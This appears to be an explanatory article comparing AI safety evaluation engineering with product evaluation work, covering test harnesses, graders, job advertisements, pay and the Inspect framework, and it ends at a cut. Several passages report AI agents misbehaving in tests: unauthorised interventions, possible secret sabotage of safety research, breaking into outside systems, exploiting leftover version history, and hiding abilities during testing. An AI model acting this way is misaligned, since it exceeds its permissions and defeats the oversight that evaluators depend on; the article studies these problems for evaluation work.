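# Safety evaluation engineering compared with product evaluation and quality engineering

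## What the two jobs are and what an evaluation harness does

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which someone gives the system an input and applies a rule to the output. Two groups of engineers write these tests. Product evaluation and quality engineers check that an AI product does what its users need and keeps doing it after each change. Safety evaluation engineers check whether a model could help cause serious harm and whether it acts against its instructions. Both groups work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and increasingly on agents, which are language models with tools and memory that act in many steps.

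### One coding agent, tested twice

The AI company Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code. When a developer gives it a bug report, it reads the code, edits files and runs tests until it considers the bug fixed. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's product engineers wanted it to be less wordy, so they added a line to its system prompt, the standing instructions that open every session. The line limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and the company shipped the change on April 16. Later, while investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse, engineers deleted lines of the prompt to see each one's effect and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for two models, and the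 engineers withdrew the line on April 20.

Anthropic also tests the models inside Claude Code for other things. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's pre-release tests, covers chemical and biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and whether the model could do the work of the company's own researchers. Testers also ran the model in Claude Code without the extra safeguards that protect the live product. It helped with benign and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often.

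Another group of tests concerns authority. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes scenarios in which an agent at an AI company has broad permission to edit code and run experiments, and could secretly sabotage a project instead of refusing the work or raising concerns. Several models took the milder step of intervening without authorisation and then admitting it.

None of this has much to do with whether the agent fixes the ticket, so an agent could resolve every ticket and still do badly on all of it.

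### One trial, from task to total

Both teams use much the same kind of evaluation harness, the software that runs tests end to end. An example task from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for teams that build agents, is useful for following a single run. The agent has to fix a login system that lets people in when the password field is empty.

The task consists of that instruction plus the criteria for success, which here are that two named tests pass, one for an empty password and one for a missing password. Each attempt is a trial, and a harness usually runs several trials of each task because a model's output varies from run to run. Good tasks are harder to write than they look. Anthropic's standard is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, fell short of this standard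 where its instructions asked for a script without naming a file path but its tests checked for the script at one specific path. An agent could write a correct script, save it somewhere else, and fail.

Next the harness prepares a clean environment, usually a fresh copy of the code in a sandbox, which isolates the agent's actions from everything else. The copy needs to be fresh because anything left over from earlier trials can distort scores. In some internal tests, Anthropic noticed that Claude was gaining an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials. Scores can also be too low if several trials run short of the same memory and fail together, since those failures give no information about the agent.

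The software around the model, called the agent harness or scaffold, then sends it the instruction and a list of tools. The model responds with a request to use a tool, for instance to open the login code. The scaffold carries out the request and returns the result, and this loop repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on messages, time or cost. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework that both kinds of engineer can use, has this kind of loop built in. The trial tests the scaffold as well as the model, so the score reflects both.

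In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how models would behave inside Claude Code if Anthropic's own researchers were using it. They reverse-engineered Claude Code's tools and its pattern of requests, then had a second language model play the user and make up the tools' replies. The environment was therefore largely simulated, and much of their effort went into making it convincing.

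While the agent works, the harness records every message, tool call and result in a transcript, which product teams usually call a trace. The transcript differs from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. If an agent says it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, and the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Evaluators can also use transcripts later for purposes nobody had in mind when the test ran. For example, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of past cyber evaluations and found three cases of its models breaking into real outside systems.

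Finally, the harness combines the grades into a total. For the login bug, it might require a pass from every grader, or compare a weighted sum of their scores with a threshold. It then averages over trials and tasks. How scores are combined can depend on what the tester wants to know. In Souly and Kirk's set-up, the model playing the user could rewind the conversation and try another approach when the tested model refused or suspected a test, so one trial could have several branches. If a trial has four branches and the bad behaviour appears only in the second, scoring the last branch gives 0, scoring whether it appears in any branch gives 1, and averaging gives 0.25. Souly and colleagues defined all three measures. For sabotage, they plotted the rate of flags on at least one branch, which is the natural choice when looking for behaviour that should never happen.

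### Code, model and human graders

A code grader is a program that checks for specific, definite results. In the login example, it runs the two tests, scans the new code for known faults and checks the security log for a blocked login. Code graders are fast, cheap to run and repeatable, but they can reject valid answers. On a benchmark called CORE-Bench, one marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The benchmark also had ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% at first, and 95% after Anthropic fixed the bugs and used a less restrictive scaffold.

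A model grader, or LLM judge, is a language model that grades outputs against written criteria, such as whether the repaired code is readable. It can grade open-ended answers, but its verdicts vary between runs and need checking against human ones. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends 100 to 200 human-labelled examples for each type of failure, including many passes and many fails.

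That advice is sound for a support chatbot, which will produce many failures. Souly and colleagues could not have followed it, because they found no confirmed sabotage and so had no true examples to tune their LLM judge on. They gave the judge notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in each scenario. When people reviewed a subset of the transcripts it had flagged, every one they reviewed was a false alarm.

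Human graders therefore have the final say for both groups. They are slow and expensive, and Anthropic suggests that product teams reserve them for calibration and questions of taste, but the sabotage study's result depended on their grades.

When evaluating products, Anthropic warns against grading the exact steps an agent takes, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer never thought of, and it is often better to grade what the agent produced. Safety engineers often have to do the opposite, because a test of whether agents respect their limits must examine the steps. A grader that checked only the result would pass an agent that fixed the login bug after switching off a check that blocked it.

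### Four kinds of test

Product teams run two kinds of test, which differ in their expected pass rates. Quality tests cover tasks the agent still struggles with, so they should start with a low pass rate that leaves the team room to improve. A regression suite covers tasks the agent already handles and should pass at close to 100%, so that any drop signals that something has broken. Tasks move from the quality tests to the regression suite as the product matures. The guide on hamel.dev is more cautious about perfect scores and suggests that a 70% pass rate may show that a test is challenging the system. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the guide also supports running a cheap code check on every change, even when every example passes. It recommends retiring expensive tests that no longer find problems.

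A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that could enable serious harm. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes CB-1, which relates to making known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, which relates to novel ones. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because the model still shows several weaknesses that Anthropic had thought ruled out CB-2 for an earlier model. The result of such an evaluation is used to decide on release and safeguards, rather than being added to a list of bugs to fix.

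A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities is reassuring, so testers should be suspicious of it. Anthropic tells product teams that when a frontier model fails a task in all of many trials, the usual explanation is a broken task. A safety team that sees only zeros has to rule that out, and also the possibility that the model could do the task but declined. For its test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, which makes refusals affect the score less.

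An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave. Souly and colleagues started from a threat model (a stated account of how a harm could come about) in which an AI research assistant inside an AI company quietly sabotages safety research. They asked four models to help monitor or alter another model, which in some cases had the same name as the model being tested, and gave them opportunities to do bad work. The two most recent Claude models tested often refused outright. The reviewers confirmed no sabotage by any of the four, though the researchers concede that a model might sabotage work only when highly confident that nobody would catch it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts a group of alignment tests, with names such as "Respecting Warnings", under the heading "Obeying Restrictions" and keeps its capability assessments in a separate chapter.

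Harm is worth measuring separately from competence because models that are about equally competent can differ in how much harm they do. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), a sandbox simulation of crime, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out their turns without failure at rates of 85.2% and 84.2%, but their rates of what the paper calls over-harm were 18.3% and 5.0%.

The phrase "capability eval" is therefore easy to misread. Anthropic's guide for product teams uses it for quality tests, where a rising score is an improvement. In safety work it usually means a dangerous-capability evaluation, and a rising score may require the company to add safeguards or hold the model back. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers and regulators talk of capability evaluations when they want to know whether a system is safe to deploy, while companies that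 adopt AI use the same term when they want to know whether it can automate a given task. Two engineers who have each spent three years on capability evals may have done almost entirely different work.

### Tests before release and records of live use

Everything so far happens before real users are involved. Observability means recording and analysing what a system does with its users once it is deployed. A product team samples live traces, runs graders over them in the background and counts the failures. This differs from a guardrail, which checks a response before the user sees it and can block it.

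Tests before release run the system on inputs that someone chose, usually with known right answers. Live records show what people actually send, how often, and how the system responds, but they don't include right answers. For this reason, hamel.dev recommends checking each change against small, purpose-built test sets and using LLM judges on sampled traffic to find new kinds of failure, which then become test cases.

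A bug in Claude Code shows how a fault can pass pre-release checks and still be hard to identify from user reports. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, making the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug, which appeared only in stale sessions, got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and staff use of the product. Users ran into it, but Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal complaints and took more than a week to find the cause.

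Safety teams have their own reasons to look at both. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators examine a model during training, before release and in use, because behaviour visible halfway through training may leave no trace in the finished model, and because a model can hide an ability during a test. Some teams now use live records to improve their tests. Souly and colleagues checked whether their simulation looked real by comparing it with logs of Claude Code sessions at their own institute, and OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour by simulating the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent. For the gravest harms, a safety team cannot adopt the product team's habit of shipping, watching and repairing, because the records would reveal the problem only after the harm had happened.

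### Three possible answers

Safety and product evaluation engineers share tools and techniques, but this may be weak evidence that their jobs are the same, since accountants and physicists both use spreadsheets. Both groups write tasks, build sandboxes, read transcripts and dispute their LLM judges' scores. Inspect's documentation offers the same framework for evaluating coding, knowledge and behaviour. Anthropic recommends using a second model to play the customer when testing a support agent, and uses the same method to stress-test its models for alignment. If the jobs are the same, a good product evaluation engineer could join a safety team and learn the subject matter while working there.

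Another answer is that the two jobs share infrastructure but differ in the judgement they require. A harness will run any task loaded into it, but people have to decide which failures to look for, when to trust a score of zero and what a score justifies doing. A product team mostly bases these decisions on error analysis, which means reading transcripts and counting what went wrong, whereas a safety team starts with a threat model and may have no failures to count. Anthropic has found a similar division useful even in ordinary evaluation work, where dedicated teams own the core infrastructure while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks. On this view, an engineer moving between the two jobs can reuse some skills but has to learn others. It is less clear where infrastructure ends and judgement begins. Souly and colleagues' copy of Claude Code would normally count as infrastructure,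 but building it took a good deal of judgement about what a model on the lookout for tests might detect as fake.

Another view is that these are separate disciplines that happen to use similar software. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI work, which demonstrates what a system can do and focuses on the average case, with alignment work, which has to show what nobody can make the system do and focuses on the worst case. By that standard, a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Burden and colleagues provide some support for this view in a survey that sorts more than 125 papers into six paradigms with different goals, methods and cultures. Benchmarking papers mostly compare systems by average performance, while safety evaluations look for extreme cases and draw on people from security and biology. If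 this view is right, experience in one job could even mislead an engineer in the other, by teaching them to accept the wrong score as good enough.

Neither source settles the matter. The survey covers research papers, and none of its six paradigms is a product team's regression suite. Burden and colleagues also call their categories far from rigid and note that developers of the most advanced models already mix benchmarks with safety evaluations. Product engineers have also had to consider the worst case. hamel.dev's examples include a legal assistant that might disclose confidential information, and the advice there is to run an expensive judge before every release even though every test already passes.

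## What job advertisements, surveys and career moves show

Employers look for fairly similar people for safety evaluation and product evaluation, at least when they hire engineers to keep the tests running. We would expect this similarity if the two were the same job.

### Six safety jobs and six product jobs

Of the safety advertisements, the one from METR (2026) has the least to do with safety. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether the most advanced AI models threaten humanity. In March it advertised for a Cloud Evals Infrastructure Engineer to look after the machines on which it runs Inspect. The engineer has to keep many thousands of containers (isolated environments in which programs run) going at once, and also shares ordinary IT work such as managing colleagues' accounts. METR requires eight years of professional experience with cloud infrastructure, expertise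 in Amazon's cloud services, Python, and experience of continuous integration (CI), which reruns automated tests whenever someone changes the code. It lists familiarity with "the wacky world of AI safety" as a nice-to-have.

Two other METR jobs are closer to the tests. The *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* connects new models to METR's scaffolds, runs them on tasks, checks the results and writes them up. The job requires software engineering, speed and close reading, including the ability to spot bugs in transcripts. A sense of which analyses are worth running is optional. METR created a more unusual job, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, as AI agents began to cause security incidents. The investigator spends up to several weeks at a time inside an AI company, working out what its agents did and attacking its monitoring systems to test them. METR wants someone who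 has investigated severe security breaches from start to finish.

Apollo Research, in London, worries mainly about models that appear to share their developers' aims while evading oversight. Its spring 2025 advertisement for an *Evals Software Engineer* requires experience writing production-quality Python. Experience with LLM evaluations, security or Amazon's cloud is a bonus, as is an interest in AI safety.

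Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* is a job on the team that tests models against the danger thresholds in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Candidates don't need a background in AI research or expertise in any particular risk. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* job is more demanding because it calls for someone who already knows about AI safety. The work includes designing tests "grounded in real threat models" for risks such as weapons and cyber attacks.

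The product employers are a mixed group. Glean sells an AI assistant that works with a company's own documents and software. Its *Machine Learning Engineer, LLM Evals & Observability* needs Go, Python and experience with large data pipelines, and will build LLM judges and check them against human judgement. Pydantic's *Evals & Continuous Learning Engineer* will build evaluation software that other product teams use. Pydantic expects applicants to know LLM judges, scoring criteria, dataset curation and statistics, and how each goes wrong.

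Distyl's *AI Engineer, Evaluation* (2026) is for an engineer who writes regression suites for the AI systems Distyl builds for large companies. Fieldguide, which makes agents for audit firms, wants its *AI Engineer, Quality* to test every new model on all the important audit tasks within hours of its release. Docket AI wants an engineer who can trace a customer's complaint through the system to its cause and will have tests blocking bad changes within 60 days. OpenAI's *Backend Software Engineer (Evals)* measures the quality of OpenAI's own support automation, which allows a comparison of safety and product work within one company.

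The table below sorts ten skills across these twelve jobs. The tally is the author's own, and the sample is small. "Required" means the employer asks for the skill or gives the new hire work that uses it. "Optional" means the skill appears only among the extras or as one of several acceptable backgrounds. Any employer missing from a cell either doesn't mention the skill or says applicants don't need it. Eight of the twelve advertisements come from the employers' own hiring pages. The other four, for METR's execution and forensics jobs, OpenAI's Preparedness job and Fieldguide's job, come from job boards.

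| Skill | Safety jobs | Product jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Production code, usually Python | Required by all six | Required by all six |
| Cloud services and containers | Required: METR cloud, METR execution, METR forensics, Anthropic. Optional: Apollo Research | Optional: Docket AI |
| CI or regression testing | Required: METR cloud, METR forensics, Apollo Research | Required by all six |
| Data pipelines and storage | Required: METR forensics, Apollo Research. Optional: METR cloud | Required by all except Distyl |
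| LLM judges and other automated graders | Required: METR forensics, OpenAI | Required: Glean, Pydantic, Distyl, Docket AI |
| Monitoring of AI systems in live use | Required: METR forensics. Optional: OpenAI | Required by all six |
| User feedback and metrics | None | Required: Glean, Pydantic, Distyl, Docket AI |
| Security or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Required: METR cloud, METR forensics, Anthropic, OpenAI. Optional: Apollo Research | Required: Docket AI |
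| Expertise in the subject under test, other than security | Optional: OpenAI | None |
| Threat modelling | Required: OpenAI | None |

The skills employers ask for in advertisements don't always match the duties they describe. Docket AI lists knowledge of CI as a nice-to-have, although the new hire's tests have to be running in CI by the second month. It also lists a background in red-teaming as optional, although the job includes maintaining a collection of attacks. Skills missing from an advertisement may still matter to the employer. None of the product employers requires cloud skills, but they probably still need them and may have other engineers who run the servers.

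Even so, some gaps are too wide to be explained by wording. All six product jobs involve monitoring an AI system in live use. Only the forensics job clearly does among the safety jobs, although OpenAI accepts monitoring experience as one of several backgrounds. Other safety engineers do monitor running systems, but for different reasons. METR's cloud engineer monitors servers, partly with Datadog, a tool that Docket AI also names. Anthropic's team has built monitoring that catches jumps in a model's capabilities during training. Engineers from either team would know the tools but might never have checked whether customers were satisfied.

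For product evaluation work, Docket AI wants someone who can run A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product, and work out how many users a test needs to detect a given improvement. Glean wants someone who thinks about what test scores before release predict about users' experience. None of the safety employers asks for similar skills.

Both kinds of work use continuous integration (CI), but for different purposes. Apollo Research describes a project to speed up its CI and remove flaky tests, which pass or fail at random. These tests check Apollo's own software, so that researchers can trust the tools they use to examine other companies' models. At Docket AI, the evaluations run in CI, and a poor score stops a change from reaching customers. An engineer could set up either with the same software, but the Docket engineer also has to choose the minimum score for release.

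Expertise in the subject under test is nearly absent from both columns, although it looks like the obvious difference between testing a model for help with bioweapons and testing one that prepares audits. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need expertise in specific risk areas, and Fieldguide tells them the same about experience with audit and accounting. Both companies employ subject experts. Anthropic wants its engineer to build tools that let these experts write their own evaluations, while Fieldguide's engineer will create test data with them. Distyl lists the ability to get judgements from experts and turn them into graders as a separate requirement. On this evidence, a good product evaluation engineer doesn't need to know biology to move into safety work.

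### Running tests and designing them

The two fields overlap most in infrastructure. The METR cloud job would suit an experienced engineer from almost any large web company, even one who never learned about AI safety. METR's *Senior Software Engineer* job involves Python, TypeScript, Docker, Kubernetes and Amazon's cloud, which are all common at companies that have nothing to do with AI. OpenAI's support-automation job asks for four years of backend engineering, experience of distributed systems or data pipelines, and evaluation pipelines that others can reproduce and extend. Someone who could do that job would be a reasonable candidate for the Apollo software job, which has fewer firm requirements.

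METR's requirements for people who design safety tests are very different from those for the cloud engineer, even though both work on the same evaluations. For a role developing tests of whether AI can do AI research, METR wants someone to design tasks that can show whether a model is dangerous, compare models with human performance, and find out how different kinds of elicitation change the results. Its ideal candidate is a machine learning researcher with substantial experience of the most advanced language models.

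Apollo Research has also advertised separately for researchers, for software engineers who build internal tools, and for an evals engineer who tests new models from the major AI companies every couple of weeks. The *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* role it advertised in 2025 includes building tests for properties related to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers don't share. The division isn't strict, since its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)* role is for someone who enjoys building and automating efficient pipelines as well as testing models.

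Some design skills carry over. OpenAI's Preparedness researcher defines datasets, graders and scoring criteria, and has to keep existing tests from becoming outdated. Docket AI asks for experience in designing scoring criteria, organising human review and measuring how much reviewers agree, and Pydantic's requirements are similar. An applicant from either company could do much of the OpenAI job from the first day.

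The rest would be less familiar. The Preparedness researcher has to connect each test to a threat model, advise on how high a score should count as dangerous, and write reports that executives can rely on when deciding whether to launch a model. Product engineers also set acceptance scores, but they can adjust them when customers complain, and a threshold for biological weapons can't be set that way.

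Threat modelling is also a full-time job at OpenAI. The person hired as *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* will work out how AI could contribute to biological attacks, cyber attacks and loss of control, and then check with the technical staff that the company's tests cover those risks. Applicants need deep experience of threat modelling, risk analysis or adversarial thinking, and must know how AI evaluations work, but the requirements don't mention programming.

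Having a separate threat modeller makes it easier for engineers to move from product work into safety evaluation, because they can build tests from a threat model that someone else has written. The separate role is also good evidence that threat modelling takes expertise, since companies do not usually create full-time posts for skills their engineers could learn quickly. The Preparedness researcher still has to understand the threat model well enough to notice when a test no longer matches it.

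Anthropic's role falls somewhere between running tests and designing them. The engineer builds pipelines that can run thousands of versions of an evaluation, and tries to find the limits of what models can do. One past project connected Claude to new tools to bring out its full ability in a particular field. Anthropic asks for a "hacker mindset" and a relentless drive to find gaps. These qualities are harder to verify than eight years of cloud work, and people could have acquired them in security or product testing.

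The same advertisement lists Inspect and Promptfoo as examples of evaluation frameworks that a strong candidate may have used. Inspect came from a government safety institute, while Promptfoo is a tool developers use to test their own AI applications. For this job, at least, Anthropic is willing to count experience with either.

### Jobs that combine both kinds of work

Anthropic also advertises a job, *Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals* (2026), that is hard to classify as either safety or product work. The engineer tests whether Claude assists with misuse such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and influence operations. They build test sets partly from patterns in real traffic and put them into pipelines that run during training, after every change to a prompt or agent, and before release. Apart from the subject matter, the work is close to what Docket AI wants.

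The engineer also evaluates an AI agent that searches Anthropic's traffic for people misusing Claude. The measures include precision, the share of the agent's flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real abusers it finds. Both require known cases of abuse, which a company with many users can collect. The sabotage study by Souly and colleagues had no comparable set of known cases. Safety and product evaluation jobs seem to merge most easily where the harm is common enough to leave records.

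Anthropic asks for at least eight years in software or machine learning engineering, experience with data pipelines and strong data analysis skills. It prefers but doesn't require experience in content moderation, abuse detection or red-teaming. The minimum qualifications include caring deeply about AI safety, a stronger requirement than METR sets for its cloud engineer.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* advertisement is for an engineer to lead the design of a single platform that measures both what models can do and how safe they are. One example project is a system that automatically detects when performance or safety gets worse. Anthropic would welcome a background in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits, which suggests that it sees measurement as a skill separate from what is being measured. Other safety teams work alongside this one, so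 the shared platform hasn't merged all of this work into one job.

### Pay

Pay might show whether employers consider safety skills scarcer. The table leaves out Apollo Research, Pydantic and Docket AI because their advertisements don't state pay.

| Job | Stated annual pay | Minimum years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Distyl, evaluation | $150,000–250,000 | 2 |
| Fieldguide, quality | $170,000–220,000 | 1 |
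| Glean, evaluation and observability | $200,000–300,000 | 2 |
| OpenAI, support automation | $266,000–445,000 | 4 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | $280,000–425,000 | Not stated |
| METR, cloud infrastructure | $285,548–428,581 | 8 |
| METR, evaluation execution | $286,000–503,000 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | $310,000–460,000 | Not stated |
| METR, cyberforensics | $402,048–578,583 | Not stated |

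Safety work's much higher pay seems to be due mostly to the employer. The fairest comparison is within OpenAI, where the Preparedness pay range starts $44,000 above the support-automation range and ends $15,000 above it. The difference is modest, the ranges mostly overlap, and the jobs may differ in seniority.

The midpoint of the salary range is about $356,000 for OpenAI's product job, $357,000 for METR's cloud job and $353,000 for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy job. METR has to recruit from the same pool as the large AI companies, and its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with theirs. Glean, Distyl and Fieldguide pay lower salaries, perhaps partly because they accept people with only a year or two of experience. Company shares make pay harder to compare because their eventual value is unknown.

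The forensics job's pay range begins more than $115,000 above those for METR's other two jobs, and its requirements are those of a senior security investigator. If there is a premium here, it is for security experience, which someone could acquire without running an AI evaluation.

### What product teams do in practice

Employers may mention automated graders and pipelines in job advertisements long before they have any. For product evaluation, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Melissa Pan and colleagues, is a useful check on those advertisements. The researchers surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 detailed case studies through interviews, covering 26 fields in all. They found that 74% depend mainly on human evaluation.

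Product jobs seem less automated than their advertisements suggest. Four of the six product employers want LLM judges, but the typical team in the survey still relies on people to decide whether an agent has done well. METR also wants people who can read and judge an agent's work, since it asks for someone who can spot bugs in transcripts. This may be the most widely shared skill, even though advertisements rarely list it separately.

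Safety investigations can involve much more reading, however. Pan and colleagues also found that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, which a reviewer can follow quickly. The incidents that METR's forensic investigators study can run to tens of thousands of actions, and METR wants them to build pipelines in which language models sort transcripts, group similar behaviour and flag deception. Someone who has reviewed short support conversations has practised the right kind of judgement, but not at that scale.

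The survey is limited because its respondents chose to take part and reported on their own practice, which people tend to describe favorably. It also dates from 2025, and agents have since become capable of much longer tasks. It covers agents in production, so it gives no figure for safety teams to compare with its 74%.

### Moves between the two fields

Someone who has moved between the two fields would be better evidence than any list of job requirements. The best-known example is J.J. Allaire, who founded RStudio, a company that makes software for statisticians and data scientists, and later led the creation of Inspect. He has also given a guest lecture on Inspect in a course on evaluating AI products. His career fits the pattern in the advertisements because he brought to safety evaluation long experience of building tools that other people use for analysis. It is weak evidence of whether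 an ordinary product evaluation engineer could design a test for sabotage.

AI labs have also sought out teams that build evaluation tools. Humanloop sold such tools to product teams, and Pydantic still lists it among the products whose former staff it would like to hire. Humanloop's team joined Anthropic in August 2025, bringing product evaluation experience to a company that also does safety testing. Anthropic has plenty of product work for them too, so this isn't a clear case of people changing fields. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which developers use to check the quality of AI applications and look for security weaknesses in them. The purchase shows that OpenAI wanted the tool and its makers, but not how much those makers would need to learn to work on Preparedness.

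Apollo Research is moving towards product work. *Careers at Apollo* describes the organisation as building an AI security product. According to an Apollo hiring post, the product, Watcher, is meant to catch agents that deceive their users, exaggerate what they have done, undermine oversight or exceed their instructions. So Apollo wants to watch for some of the same behaviour in live use that it looks for in tests.

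Apollo has advertised for a product engineering manager, a full-stack engineer, a product security engineer and a forward deployed engineer, a job that usually involves working directly with customers. These advertisements suggest that Apollo is selling Watcher or intends to, although they don't establish that anyone has bought it. They also suggest that a team skilled in safety evaluation doesn't automatically have the skills to run a product, since Apollo could otherwise have moved some of its researchers into these jobs instead of recruiting.

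These moves show that an employer thought each person worth hiring, but not how much the person had to learn afterwards or how many others tried the same move and failed. Hiring tests give a slightly better idea of what a newcomer needs on arrival. METR's process can include a coding test, paid work to do at home and an in-person trial of about two days, which lets applicants demonstrate skills that don't appear on a CV. For its software job, Apollo Research sets a take-home test of about two hours and holds technical interviews based on the work itself. It advises applicants to prepare by building evaluations of agents in Inspect, which a product engineer can do at home.

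## What the software shows about shared and separate needs

Anyone can follow Apollo's advice, because Inspect is free and installs with one command. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops it with Meridian Labs, which J.J. Allaire founded. Most of Inspect would make sense to an engineer who had only tested customer-support agents. The rest is there mostly because the tested agent might attack the computer it runs on.

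Features are useful evidence of what engineers need, since someone spent time building them, but weaker evidence of what engineers do, because plenty of software has features that hardly anyone uses.

### The parts of Inspect

An Inspect evaluation, called a "task", combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of individual tests, called "samples", each with an input and usually a target, such as the right answer. The solver produces an answer, either with a single call to a model or with a full agent, and the scorer grades it.

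The evaluation below checks whether an agent can find a shipping date for a shop's customer.

```python
from inspect_ai.tool import bash
from inspect_ai.scorer import includes
from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample
from inspect_ai.agent import react
from inspect_ai import Task, task

@task
def shipping_date():
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(
            input="When did order 1042 ship? See orders.csv. "
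                  "Give the date as YYYY-MM-DD.",
            target="2026-09-14",
            files={"orders.csv": "id,shipped\n1042,2026-09-14\n"},
        )],
        solver=react(tools=[bash()]),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=20,
        epochs=5,
    )
```

Inspect copies the order file into a fresh Docker container, gives the agent a tool for running shell commands and stops it after 20 messages. It runs five trials, which it calls epochs, and passes each one whose final answer contains the date. The question has to specify a date format because the scorer looks for an exact piece of text and would fail an answer that gave the date as "14 September 2026". The scorer would also pass an agent that pasted the whole file into its reply, which the shop might not want.

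Replacing the order file with a badly secured program and the date with a secret string turns the same code into a capture-the-flag test, an exercise in which a hacker proves success by finding hidden text. UK AISI's introductory example of such a test uses the same built-in agent, shell tool, scorer and Docker setting. The harness works the same way whether finding the text is a desirable result or a worrying one.

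Inspect logs each trial's transcript and scores. Engineers can read the log in a viewer, or apply a new scorer to it without paying to run the agent again. They can also limit a trial's messages, tokens (the fragments of text that models process), time and cost. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), a release on October 6 made Inspect block a model call before sending it if the trial had already reached its token or cost limit, which anyone who pays for model calls would want.

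The sandbox interface is a small set of functions for running commands and reading and writing files inside an isolated environment. The calls are the same whether the environment is a container on a laptop or a virtual machine on a server, so a team can strengthen the isolation without rewriting its tests. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* lists two built-in environments and six that come as separate packages. One of the built-in environments, "local", provides no isolation. Newcomers may not realize that a custom tool or scorer still runs as part of the evaluation program, outside the sandbox, and that only the work it requests through the interface happens inside.

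Product teams usually already have an agent they want to test. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes two ways to connect it to Inspect. Agents written in Python with a library such as LangChain or Pydantic AI can run in the same process as Inspect, while command-line agents such as Claude Code run in the sandbox. Either way, the agent's calls to its model go through Inspect. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* makes this simpler for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. In the example above, an engineer could replace `react(...)` with `claude_code()` without changing the rest of the test.

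### Inspect, Harbor and the product platforms

Harbor, from the makers of Terminal-Bench, runs agents on tasks in containers to evaluate and train them. Braintrust, LangSmith, Langfuse and Phoenix are platforms for teams that build AI products. LangSmith comes from the company behind LangChain, and Phoenix from Arize, which sells monitoring software. All four platforms combine tests before release with observability, and they are similar enough on the needs below to share one column.

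| Need | Inspect | Harbor | Braintrust, LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task format | Python samples with an input, a target and optional files | A folder with instructions, an environment, a test script and usually a reference solution | Dataset rows with an input and often an expected output, run through the team's own code |
| Isolation | Docker built in; Kubernetes, virtual machines and others as add-ons | A container for each trial, on a local machine or in the cloud | In the usual set-up, the tested code runs wherever the developer starts it |
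| Scale | Many samples and sandboxes in parallel, with a limit on each | Many trials in parallel, including on rented cloud sandboxes | Test cases in parallel, plus storage and search for large volumes of live traces |
| Human baselining | Built in | No equivalent; a reference solution shows that the task is possible | No equivalent; people review the system's outputs |
| CI | Runs from a command, so a CI system can start it | Runs from a command, so a CI system can start it | Direct support, such as Braintrust's GitHub integration and LangSmith's for the test tool pytest |
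| Live traffic | None in Inspect itself | None | A main purpose of the platform |
| User feedback | None | None | Stored with the trace it refers to |

The tools differ less in task format than they seem to. Each can store a question and its correct answer, so a competent engineer could convert a simple test from one to another in an afternoon. A test that needs three networked computers and a planted vulnerability would be much harder to move to a product platform. The platform's dataset rows have no place to describe that environment, so the team would have to build it in its own code.

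The last two rows reflect the product engineer's access to users. When a customer clicks "thumbs down", the platform attaches the click to the trace of that conversation, and an engineer can turn the trace into a new test case. Inspect has no feature for recording these clicks because its trials don't involve customers.

Human baselining means having people attempt the same tasks as the model. UK AISI's *Human Agent* describes how Inspect gives a person the same task, container and scorer as the model, along with commands for reading the instructions, pausing and submitting an answer. Inspect also records the terminal session by default. METR wants its task designers to compare models with human performance, and this software supports that comparison. An agent breaking into a test server is more worrying if skilled people need a week to do the same than if they need ten minutes. A product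 team could use a baseline to decide whether to automate a job, but it can often learn enough by asking users whether the agent saved them time.

### A common format for recording model calls

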